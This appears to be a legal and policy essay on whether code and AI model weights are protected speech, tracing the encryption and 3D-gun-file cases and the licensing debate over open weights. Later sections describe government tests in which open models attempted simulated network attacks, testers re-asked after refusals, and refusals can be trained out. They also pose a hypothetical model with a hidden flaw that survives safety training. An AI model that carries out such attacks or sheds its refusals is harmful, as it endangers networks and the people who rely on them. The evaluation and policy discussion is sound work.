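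Corley is the most detailed of the older rulings and still binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Someone who publishes code can cite it to argue that the First Amendment covers code, and the government can cite it to argue that the restriction is still lawful. It is less relevant to export controls, because the copyright law in Corley did not require anyone to apply for a license before publishing. A licensing system might be a prior restraint even where a ban like the one in Corley is lawful.

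### The State Department and the Liberator

The next major dispute brought back the prior restraint argument. Cody Wilson founded Defense Distributed, a Texas organization, in 2012. In May 2013 it released files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department ordered Wilson to remove them. Von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?* explains that the department considered the files technical data under the ITAR and believed that posting them on the open internet released them to foreigners without approval.

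Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have let it post the files while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit refused in 2016, reasoning that wrongly allowing the files online would do permanent harm, while wrongly keeping them offline would restrict the company's speech only temporarily. The majority expressly declined to decide whether the files were speech or whether the approval requirement was a prior restraint.

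One judge dissented. According to von Sohsten, the judge argued that the majority had let the government block lawful, unclassified information just by invoking national security. The judge also objected that officials had nearly unlimited discretion to refuse a license, with no meaningful judicial review.

The majority was right that publication is irreversible, but this is true of almost anything posted online, so the argument could justify blocking a great deal of speech before anyone has decided whether the government may block it. The argument was also weaker here than it would have been for a secret file, because people had downloaded the Liberator files more than 100,000 times before the takedown. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (CertPool, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*).

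In 2018 the State Department agreed to a settlement that would have let Defense Distributed publish its files freely, according to First Amendment Watch's *The 3D Guns Controversy*. Von Sohsten cites a State Department spokesman who said the Justice Department had recommended settling because it expected to lose the First Amendment argument. This is good evidence that government lawyers took the speech claim seriously, but no court ever gave the judgment they expected.

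Several states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked publication hours before it was due. The states' case was mainly about procedure, and in 2019 the judge set aside the State Department's change of position because the department had not followed the steps the law required. The federal government then moved most gun files to the Commerce Department, which kept control over machine-ready files posted online. The states challenged that move too, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing it. The courts decided which agency controlled the files without deciding whether the files were speech.

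### The New Jersey case

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed if it kept publishing gun files for state residents. That November the state made it a crime to distribute computer-aided design files and other code that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The ban covers distribution to anyone in New Jersey who lacks a gun manufacturer's license.

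Defense Distributed took its files offline and for several months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. It has published online again since 2020, but it screens visitors and refuses people outside the United States and those in New Jersey without a federal firearms license. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group with some members who wanted the files, joined the lawsuit.

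The suit started in Texas, and after a judge transferred it to New Jersey, two appeals courts disagreed at length about where it should be heard. In 2023 the New Jersey district court dismissed it because the plaintiffs had not provided enough facts about what the files expressed. The court told them what information it needed and offered them a chance to add it, but they declined and appealed.

On February 12, 2026, a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal. Judge Krause agreed with the older cases that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that judges may not assume it does. Purely functional code, "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent," is outside the First Amendment. A person who wants its protection must show that the use of the code restricted by the law expresses or communicates ideas. A court decides this by looking at five things:

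- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use the code in context
- who is communicating through it, and to whom or to what
- its purpose, which may be to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

Krause rejected Junger's comparison of code to music. She argued that playing or composing music is always expressive, while code can make something happen that expresses nothing. She also argued that a score cannot cause an inexpressive act "by the very fact of its having been written." This second argument is weaker than it seems, because source code also does nothing until someone compiles and runs it.

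The plaintiffs had also argued that their files were speech because they were information. Krause answered with cases about navigation charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as tools, more like a compass than a book. The comparison suits a file that a printer follows line by line. But the chart case she discusses at most length concerned liability for harm caused by a faulty publication. A court can hold a chartmaker liable for an error without giving the government power to ban accurate charts.

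Her more practical argument was that the slogan would make widely supported laws harder to enforce. States punish people who distribute ransomware, and manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective code in their products. Such laws could survive even if the First Amendment covered all code, but every defendant could first raise a constitutional defense.

### Lost on the pleadings

The Third Circuit did not apply its five factors to the gun files, because the complaint lacked the necessary facts. The complaint listed file formats and referred to "files concerning" the Liberator and other weapons. Krause pointed out that such a file might contain instructions for a printer or a history of the pistol, and the statute does not restrict a history. Some of the listed files were plain text about federal gun laws. The complaint also asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic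 and political value "in the abstract," without explaining what any file expressed.

The court dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot simply file the same claims again with better facts.

Both sides have misstated how much the ruling decided. The court never decided whether the files were expressive or whether the law would survive scrutiny if they were. Yet Everytown Law, which supported New Jersey in the case, titled its piece *In groundbreaking decision, Third Circuit finds no constitutional barrier to regulating distribution*, as if the court had approved the statute. The plaintiffs, for their part, had turned down a chance to supply the missing facts, which a court would need under the new test. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) nevertheless attributes the loss largely to "legal technicalities."

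Wilson disputes that anything was missing, telling Courthouse News, "We described what they did." The complaint explained that people use design files to build and study digital models, and that the files do not run by themselves. But it did not connect those descriptions to particular files, so the judges could not tell which ones the law forbade.

For now the test binds federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, and judges elsewhere may adopt it. A judge did so within about two weeks in the Florida case *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, and denied temporary relief because that complaint also had too few facts. The ruling's largest practical effect may be that a plaintiff now has to describe the code in technical detail before a judge will ask the government to justify its restriction.

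### The petition to the Supreme Court

The full Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on April 10, 2026 (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). On August 10, Defense Distributed and the foundation asked the Supreme Court to hear it. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) raises two issues, where the case belonged and the First Amendment's coverage of code. The Court could take up only the first.

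They argue that the Third Circuit split from the Sixth over when a judge should consider what code does. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit left this to the second stage, where the government has to justify its rule. The Third Circuit also considers it at the first stage, where it can end the case. They compare code to threats and incitement, which judges can treat as speech even though their practical effects may let the government punish them. They also cite *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the D.C. Circuit observed that every other appeals court to address the issue had agreed that the First Amendment protects writing and sharing code. However, the government had conceded that point, and the challengers still failed to get an injunction.

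Krause rejected Junger's reasoning by name, but it is less clear whether this disagreement changes the result for gun files. Junger was about source code that a professor wrote to teach students, and its holding does not address how to treat a file that guides a printer. The petition's question is whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code," which assumes the code is communicative, something the complaint failed to show. The petition also describes some manufacturing files as ones that "can be prepared for" machines, while the complaint, as Krause quotes it, described them as already "ready for insertion."

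Before the Third Circuit ruled, Blackman (2020) argued more broadly in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* that the gun files are expressive "in every sense" and that the right to share them is separate from any right to print the guns. This distinction is useful because a state can punish someone for making an illegal gun without restricting a file. But New Jersey can reply that untraceable guns are hard to police once people have made them.

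New Jersey first waived its right to respond, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), but the Court requested a response on September 24. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, notes that a single justice can prompt such a request, so it reveals little about the outcome. New Jersey filed its brief opposing review on November 25. As of December 2, the Court had not decided whether to hear the case.

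### What the challengers won

Courts have been more willing to accept that the First Amendment can cover code than to strike down restrictions on it, so a ruling that code is speech is a poor predictor of who wins. Of the appeals courts in these cases, only the Bernstein panel held that a restriction on code violated the First Amendment, and the Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion. Junger ended without a decision on the export rules. Corley lost, even though the court gave his code broader First Amendment coverage than the other courts did.

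The challengers did better outside the courtroom. Karn got a letter confirming that he could export the book. Bernstein and Junger never got a final judgment, but the 2000 rules let people post encryption source code after sending a notice, which was most of what both men wanted. Industry and Congress had also pressed the government to relax its rules, so the lawsuits deserve only part of the credit. Still, government lawyers had a reason to change the rules while Bernstein's case was pending, since a loss before the larger panel could have created a binding precedent against export licensing of code.

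Defense Distributed settled with the State Department, but the states kept the settlement from taking full effect. The group still distributes its files to screened customers in most of the country, and according to the petition, people have downloaded its earlier releases millions of times.

These gains depend mostly on regulations and on how the government chooses to enforce them. The Commerce Department could restore a license requirement for public encryption code by changing its rules. No appellate precedent from these cases would prevent that, although in the Sixth Circuit the department would have to justify the requirement under Junger.

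## Whether model weights are protected speech

None of these cases involved an AI model. If courts held that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring a license to release model weights, lawmakers would not need to exempt open models from licensing. In early 2024, a Commerce Department agency asked for comments on open-weight models. Civil society groups led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla cited the encryption cases in their response and warned that export controls on publishing weights might conflict with the First Amendment.

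The argument has three premises:

- The First Amendment covers model weights.
- A license requirement for releasing them would face strict scrutiny, or the equally skeptical review that courts give to prior restraints.
- The government could not pass that review.

Most of the debate has been about whether the First Amendment covers weights at all.

### Weights as instructions to a machine

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, answers the comment by looking at what people do with weights. Cryptographers used source code like Bernstein's to explain ideas to each other. Nobody uses several gigabytes of weights that way; people download them so that a computer can run the model. Rozenshtein compares the source code of a toy model with a sample of weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even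 an expert learns nothing from reading the weights.

In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein and the law professors Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield defended SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on powerful models. They add that nobody writes weights either, because an automated training process produces them. The Supreme Court has treated conduct as communication when a person means it to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. The three argue that weights almost always fail both parts of this test. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also classifies sharing weights as conduct, and distinguishes it from a model's answers, which people may have a right to receive.

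Rozenshtein says that courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression, but the Second Circuit extended First Amendment coverage to it in *Corley*, at least when one programmer sends it to another. He also asks whether the expressive role of code outweighs its functional role, whereas the Third Circuit's 2026 ruling in the New Jersey gun-file case excludes only "purely functional" code. A file that is mostly functional but partly expressive could fail Rozenshtein's test and still pass the Third Circuit's.

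### Language models as compilations of speech

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that weights are data, not instructions. The algorithm tells the computer what to do with them. In a language model, the weights represent a large body of human speech that the developer selected. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. Because training data affects a model's answers, the Chinese government audits it to make sure that models express approved ideas.

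Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of others' speech is expressive, even if algorithms do the curating. Barthold's *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the same case to defend developers' choices of training data, goals and safeguards.

The comparison is imperfect because *NetChoice* was about social media feeds, whose users see the posts that the company selected. A chatbot's users see new text that is influenced by the company's selection but usually doesn't reproduce any of the selected documents. Paradis asks at what point encoding speech in a model strips it of protection. One possible answer is when people can no longer recover most of the original speech from the model.

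Showing that strict scrutiny applies is even harder than showing that the First Amendment covers model weights. Paradis compares a law on the size of language models to a law on the resolution of images, and expects both to face strict scrutiny. But in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court applied a more lenient standard to New York City's control of sound volume at concerts in Central Park, although the First Amendment fully protects music. The city was concerned with the music's volume rather than its message. A license requirement based on training compute or on the ability to carry out cyberattacks resembles a volume limit more than a ban on particular content, such as Fox News transcripts.

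Paradis has a stronger argument if officials refuse a license because they dislike a model's opinions. In their Lawfare article, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that courts should strike down a law that forbids AI systems from criticizing the government.

Paradis does not think the government would always lose, even if strict scrutiny applied. He notes that laws restricting speech for national security have sometimes survived it. He therefore does not argue that the Constitution gives open-weight models a complete exemption.

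### Protecting algorithms but not weights

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also separate algorithms from weights, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Paradis. Paradis would let the government regulate algorithms more easily than weights, since courts have often upheld limits on instructions for doing something harmful. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because people write them in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with other engineers, whereas they think weights instruct only a machine.

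Mark and Scher compare software to a skyscraper, whose appearance can express something while its elevator shafts just have to work. They acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is to produce language, so its structure and its expression are harder to separate. They overstate their precedent when they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*, because the panel gave no opinion on object code. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025), a later version of the paper, describes the analysis as a starting point.

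Mark and Scher think that classifying AI research is a "classic" prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect courts to accept a licensing system for model releases more readily. If courts agreed, the government could require a license to release weights but could not easily stop someone from publishing a paper that explains how to train a similar model. A foreign laboratory with enough chips could use that paper, but a small group could not.

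### The right to run a model

A license requirement also affects people who want to use a model, and Rozenshtein concedes that it might violate their rights. The government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because the game's object code is not speech, since players would lose the game itself. But he points out that most people use hosted models and do not need the weights.

That reply has weakened as open-weight models have grown more popular. Hosted access is also a poor substitute for the weights when someone needs to keep prompts private or study the model's internals. Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic showed that the government can disrupt hosted access too.

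Users could cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. An American who wants to run a Chinese open-weight model could claim a similar right to receive information. But the propaganda in *Lamont* was already speech. Mark and Scher accept that people have a right to hear speech from many sources, but argue that the crash of a falling tree does not become speech because someone listens to it.

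Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein would treat models as tools for expression, which get weaker protection than expression itself. They compare safety rules to a ban on fires during a drought, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. The comparison supports a rule aimed at dangerous abilities but not one that stops people from using ordinary models.

### Weights as scientific data

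Raw readings from a seismograph are also hard to understand by eye, yet a law against publishing them would look like censorship of science. Rozenshtein accepts that weights resemble data in that they are a highly compressed version of the training data. But he argues that people mainly use data to describe the world, and weights to make a computer do something. Paradis assumes that models of protein folding or the game of Go would get whatever protection scientific data get, and argues for stronger protection only for language models.

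The Third Circuit's gun-file ruling makes it harder to argue that weights are speech simply because they are information. The plaintiffs cited *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about selling doctors' prescription records, in which the Supreme Court remarked that creating and sharing information is speech. Judge Krause replied that the decision did not rest on that remark. She also discussed *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a case about a recording of an intercepted phone call between union officials. In that case, the Court looked at the purpose of handing over the recording, which was to let the recipient learn what the callers had said.

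Under that approach, a researcher who publishes weights as evidence for a scientific finding has a better claim to speech protection than a company that publishes them for customers to run.

### Whether interpretability makes weights readable

The claim that nobody can read weights depends on the state of research. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a model represent. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a pattern in one of the company's models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

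Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein point out that leading experts needed months and a lot of computing just to begin understanding a medium-sized model. This difficulty is a weak basis for a constitutional rule, because better tools could make the work much faster. Paradis adds that people also need a machine to read the pits on a CD, yet those pits encode protected music.

But being able to read something does not make it speech. A geologist can learn a valley's history from its rocks, although nobody put a message there. Rozenshtein quotes Kerr making the same point about a padlock, which people can study by taking it apart. Interpretability researchers often discover that a model has learned things its developers didn't know about, so their results are weak evidence that the developers were communicating those things.

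Interpretability research shows that some people exchange weights to learn from them. The *Bernstein* panel relied on similar evidence about how cryptographers used source code. This evidence therefore helps a plaintiff who shares weights for study, but not a company whose customers never examine the weights.

### Two releases under the Third Circuit's test

Suppose a company and a university group both sue over a law that requires a license to release any model's weights. The company trained a frontier model with more than 10^26 operations and posted the weights for businesses to build into products. The university group trained a small model with a deliberate hidden flaw, found that safety training failed to remove the flaw, and posted the weights with its paper so that others could check the result. The two releases fare differently under the Third Circuit's five factors.

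The weights are much the same in technical form. Each file is a list of numbers that a computer can use only with other software, which makes it more like object code than source code. That counts somewhat against both plaintiffs, though Krause warned that design files for guns might not fit neatly into those two categories, and weights may not either.

The files differ more in how people use them. Most of the company's users will run its model to write code or answer customers. The university's readers will run its model to repeat the paper's tests or find out how the flaw survived. The readers' use is close to the peer review the *Bernstein* panel described.

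The university's claim is also stronger because its researchers are addressing other researchers. The company is mostly supplying a product to customers, who load the weights onto their computers, and *Corley* gives that less protection than an exchange between programmers.

The company's purpose is to provide a working model and win business. It could also say that it released the weights to protest AI regulation. Rozenshtein thinks the First Amendment would then apply but the government could still win, as it did against the man who burned his draft card. The university group wants to support a scientific claim. Its model also has a function, but the Third Circuit's test does not exclude code that is both functional and expressive.

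The hardest question for both plaintiffs is what the weights communicate. The company could use Paradis's argument, but its complaint would have to explain which editorial choices it made and how they reach users. The university could say that the weights are evidence for its finding. The government would reply that the paper communicates the finding and the model is only a specimen, like the virus samples that need an export license even when researchers may freely discuss the virus. The university's best answer is that the finding is about these particular weights, so readers can't fully check it without them.

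The university group would have a good chance of showing that the First Amendment covers its release. The company would probably fail to show this unless its complaint described a much more expressive use. Attaching a paper would not be enough, because a court would also ask what people do with the weights. But a license requirement also burdens the researchers who download the company's model. Lawmakers could weaken a claim based on that burden by giving researchers a separate way to get access.

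The outcomes could differ even if the First Amendment covered both releases. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to show that the license requirement addressed a real harm. It could do this much more easily for a frontier model that can break into computer networks than for a small, deliberately flawed one. A law limited to models trained with more than 10^26 operations would not apply to the university's model.

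The company might do better in New York, where it could cite *Corley* on object code. A Supreme Court win for Defense Distributed might help it less than it would expect, because the question in the petition is based on the code being communicative, and the company would still have to show that its weights are.

### Licensing weights with First Amendment safeguards

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is a sensible precaution. The protections would take an agency some time, but without them, a court that later decided weights were speech could strike down the whole system.

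Mark and Scher expect courts to require new legislation before an agency could license models, so Congress may have to write the licensing system in any case. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, similarly concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

The usual starting point for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required theaters to submit films to a censorship board. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the law lacked three procedural safeguards:

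- **Deadline:** the censor must either grant a license or go to court within a short, fixed period.
- **Prompt court review:** any restraint before a judge rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation, and the final ruling must come quickly.
- **Burden on the censor:** the censor must prove that the film is unprotected.

Under these rules, an agency might have 30 days to test a model and then either approve the release of its weights or ask a judge to block it. The agency would have to prove that the model was dangerous. Mark and Scher argue that a licensing system would have enough procedural protections to survive in court. But one of their examples is drug approval, where the company must show that its product is safe. A licensing system that copied this feature would conflict with *Freedman*.

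Deadlines are also riskier for weights than for films. A court can still stop later screenings if a film board acts too late, but people will already have copies of a model's weights by the time a late agency acts. Congress could let a judge extend the pause for a model that had failed a published test, though classified evidence might slow the hearing.

Courts might not require every *Freedman* safeguard. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for park events did not need them because it did not depend on what people wanted to say. The system still needed standards clear enough for a court to enforce. A license requirement might qualify for this more lenient treatment if it were based on a model's abilities, but would not if it were based on the opinions in the model's output.

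### The June 2026 letter under *Freedman*

The letter would have failed all three *Freedman* safeguards. It imposed a license requirement immediately, with no short deadline for Commerce to lift the restriction or go to court. The restriction ended quickly only because Commerce chose to lift it. Commerce made Anthropic seek permission without first having to prove anything to a judge. Court review was largely limited to constitutional claims. The letter might have failed the Chicago standard too, since no published rule specified what would make Anthropic's models acceptable.

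The government could argue that *Freedman* did not apply, because the letter restricted access to hosted models for security reasons and did not censor any opinion. A challenger would have had to rely mainly on users' right to receive the models' answers. That claim may be stronger than one about weights, since people read the answers as text. Mark and Scher treat limits on access to hosted models and limits on open release as the same kind of prior restraint.

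A company can also bring a retaliation claim, which does not depend on whether weights or answers are speech. Noble and McSherry (2026) argue in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that the Pentagon's separate actions against Anthropic were retaliation, meant to punish an uncooperative company. Evidence that an export order had a similar motive could help a developer even if the court considered weights purely functional.

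The White House's review of frontier models raises fewer of these problems for now, because it is voluntary and exempts open weights. But its criteria are secret, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about them (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). If Congress made the review compulsory and extended it to open-weight models, it would have to publish the criteria to meet even the Chicago standard, because developers cannot challenge a refusal without knowing the criteria behind it.

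## Whether open weights are comparable to published science

The First Amendment may allow Congress to require a license to release model weights, but Congress could still decide that this would do more harm than good. The usual argument against such controls is that leaving published science uncontrolled did little harm to US security and greatly benefited the country, and that open weights resemble published science in the ways that mattered, so governments should leave open weights uncontrolled too.

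Advocates often compare open weights to software rather than research papers. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose movement produced code that now supports most of the internet. R Street's *Model Panic* compares open models to open cryptography and operating systems. Software is a closer precedent than a physics paper because people can run it. But it is less reassuring, because the government required licenses for public encryption code until 2000 and notice of each release after that.

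### What openness cost and gained

The Corson panel found, on thin evidence, that universities had leaked little to the Soviet Union. Better records would have helped only partly. Investigators can count joint papers, prosecutions and the weeks researchers spend waiting for licenses, and can sometimes trace a stolen design. But they cannot count the weapons that foreign engineers improved after reading a journal, because reading leaves no evidence.

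The gains are just as hard to measure. Anyone can count papers, or companies that grew out of academic work. To know what openness contributed, one would also have to know how much of that work would have happened under licensing, and there is no second United States with licensed physics to compare. NVIDIA's example has the same weakness. Open-source software is plainly valuable, but its value doesn't reveal what it would have cost to control a small, dangerous part of it. (NVIDIA also sells the chips that open models run on.)

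American science was never completely open, because agencies could classify research they funded. Openness may have done little harm only because agencies had that power, which they largely lack over a company's privately funded model.

A policy can do little harm for forty years and still be a mistake if it eventually permits one enormous loss, and the absence of such a loss so far is weak evidence of how likely one is. The first step of the argument is therefore convincing for ordinary research, where even officials who wanted controls had no examples of damage, but it is unproven for the most dangerous work.

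### Explanations and working tools

A scientific paper explains how its authors got a result, and readers must repeat the work to get it themselves. In an open-weight release, the developer hands over the result but usually withholds part of the method. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, distinguishes such releases from fully open ones like OLMo, whose developers also publish the training data and code so that others can replicate the model. OLMo is much closer to published science than a typical open-weight model.

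Still, scientists publish datasets and software as well as explanations, and some of them need weights for their research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it needs them for part of its own safety work. The analogy is good for those researchers but weaker for the many people who download a model just to use it, since they don't have to understand it first.

For security, the most important difference between open weights and published papers is how much skill the user needs. In 1982 the intelligence agencies worried less about papers than about know-how, which visitors had to spend months in a laboratory to learn. A capable model supplies some of that know-how. In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack has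 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model got to step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers gave it initial access, and the network had no active defenders, so this was far easier than attacking a bank. But a person directing the model would not have needed to know how to perform the 32 steps.

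Hardware is less of an obstacle than the size of the models suggests. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, the file would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. But users can rent machines or pay a company that hosts the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full-length attempt at the same simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

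Publishing a model's weights also helps defenders less than publishing a program's source code. When an outsider finds a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers can fix it and everyone can install the update. Inspecting weights still reveals little, and releasing an updated model does not change the copies people already have.

Defenders gain much more from running models than from reading them. Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in remarks prepared for its annual report that AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Hosted models also provide much of this benefit. R Street's own example of AI finding hundreds of flaws in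 the Firefox browser involved Claude Mythos, a hosted model. Open weights also let a bank search its confidential code without sending it to anyone, using a model that no supplier can alter or withdraw.

### Who makes open models

Thousands of laboratories can do publishable research, so a government that licensed it would have to supervise all of them. Far fewer companies can train a leading model, which would make licensing more practical if they were all under the same government, but they are not. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, wrote in October that without two new American models, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. There are fewer developers than models, since one company can release several, but Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, were already describing a diverse group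 of Chinese developers a year earlier.

Export officials also consider foreign availability, meaning whether foreigners can get a comparable item elsewhere. If they can, a control denies them little. In this respect, open weights closely resemble published science. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a general index of ability and found the day when a publicly available closed model first matched it. The best open model on December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was at a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. A foreigner who was refused Ergo could therefore download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a better model.

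Open weights stop resembling published science at the level of the newest closed models. On Raschka's index, the closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, so a foreigner could not download an open equivalent of Fable 5.2. Publishing weights at that level would make such a model available to download for the first time.

Other estimates of the gap are similar. Mozilla, which favors open AI, calculated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. It also found that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in roughly eleven months.

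That would be a poor forecast, because followers can copy methods that leaders have to discover, and that advantage shrinks as they catch up. The gap also has not narrowed steadily on Raschka's measure. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

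### What open weights add for attackers

Researchers call the risk added by open release the marginal risk, meaning how much more harm people can do with a model's weights than with what they would otherwise have, such as hosted models, ordinary hacking software and human help. Knowing how dangerous a model is isn't enough to determine this risk.

AISI ran two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from those a data analyst might manage to those that need an expert. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier, though AISI considers that comparison weaker because it has fewer such simulations. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months between open and closed models.

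The later joint test found a much larger difference in the most serious skill. The testers gave models 41 known vulnerabilities in the software Chrome uses to run web code. The best closed models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 did this with none. Open models can therefore have a short average lag and still be far behind in a particular dangerous ability. AISI also cautioned that its own result was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

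However, the gap may be smaller for attackers than in the tests, because the testers disabled safeguards that stay on in the public versions of the American closed models. A criminal might prefer a weaker model that does not refuse, and people can often train the refusals out of an open one. AISI's testers did not need to retrain the models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, they asked again, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In a separate assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models CAISI had tested.

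Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. This is right about the security of the user's own data, and a hospital may be safer running a model on its own servers. But the same model can still help someone else attack the hospital.

Evidence of misuse is recent and hard to interpret. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers combined automated hacking tools, originally written for security testing, with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The tools did not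 give typical attackers new capabilities.

This is good evidence that AI has lowered the cost of attacks, but it leaves the marginal risk of open weights uncertain. The agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access. Without open models, some attackers would have switched to resellers. Others might have given up, because a reseller can lose its accounts, while a downloaded model keeps working. Measuring the marginal risk directly would require comparing attackers who had an open model with similar attackers who had only the alternatives, which neither the NCSC's report nor the AISI tests did.

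The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some protection. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that closed models are about six months ahead, which would leave time to warn people and prepare if open models became dangerous. That time helps only organizations that repair their systems, and it can be short. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days after a closed model reached the same level on Raschka's index.

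### Exempting open models completely

Even if open weights resemble published science in some ways, a full exemption may not be the best policy, because milder controls might prevent most of the harm while preserving most of the benefit.

R Street makes the best case for a full exemption by asking whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. This reasoning supports releasing Ergo today, since a better Chinese model is already available. Brookings adds that penalizing open models would favor closed ones and cede leadership in open models to other countries. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls for a safe harbor for open weights. Safe harbors generally protect people from liability if they meet set conditions, so they can be narrower than an exemption.

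The answer to R Street's question differs for each model, but a full exemption would apply regardless of the answer. It would treat the first open model able to break into well-defended networks the same as the twentieth. Developers may also change their plans to qualify for the exemption. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the AI Diffusion Rule, by leaving out published weights, gave countries with limited access to American chips a reason to turn to open-source AI as a way around the restrictions.

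### Drawing a threshold

A threshold would control only the most dangerous open models. *Beyond the Binary* recommends a tiered version, in which how openly developers release a model depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. The attraction is that a university could release a small model without extra work, while a company would have to justify releasing a frontier model. China may be adopting a similar approach. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes an emerging policy of free release for basic models, security review for frontier models and domestic use only for the most sensitive.

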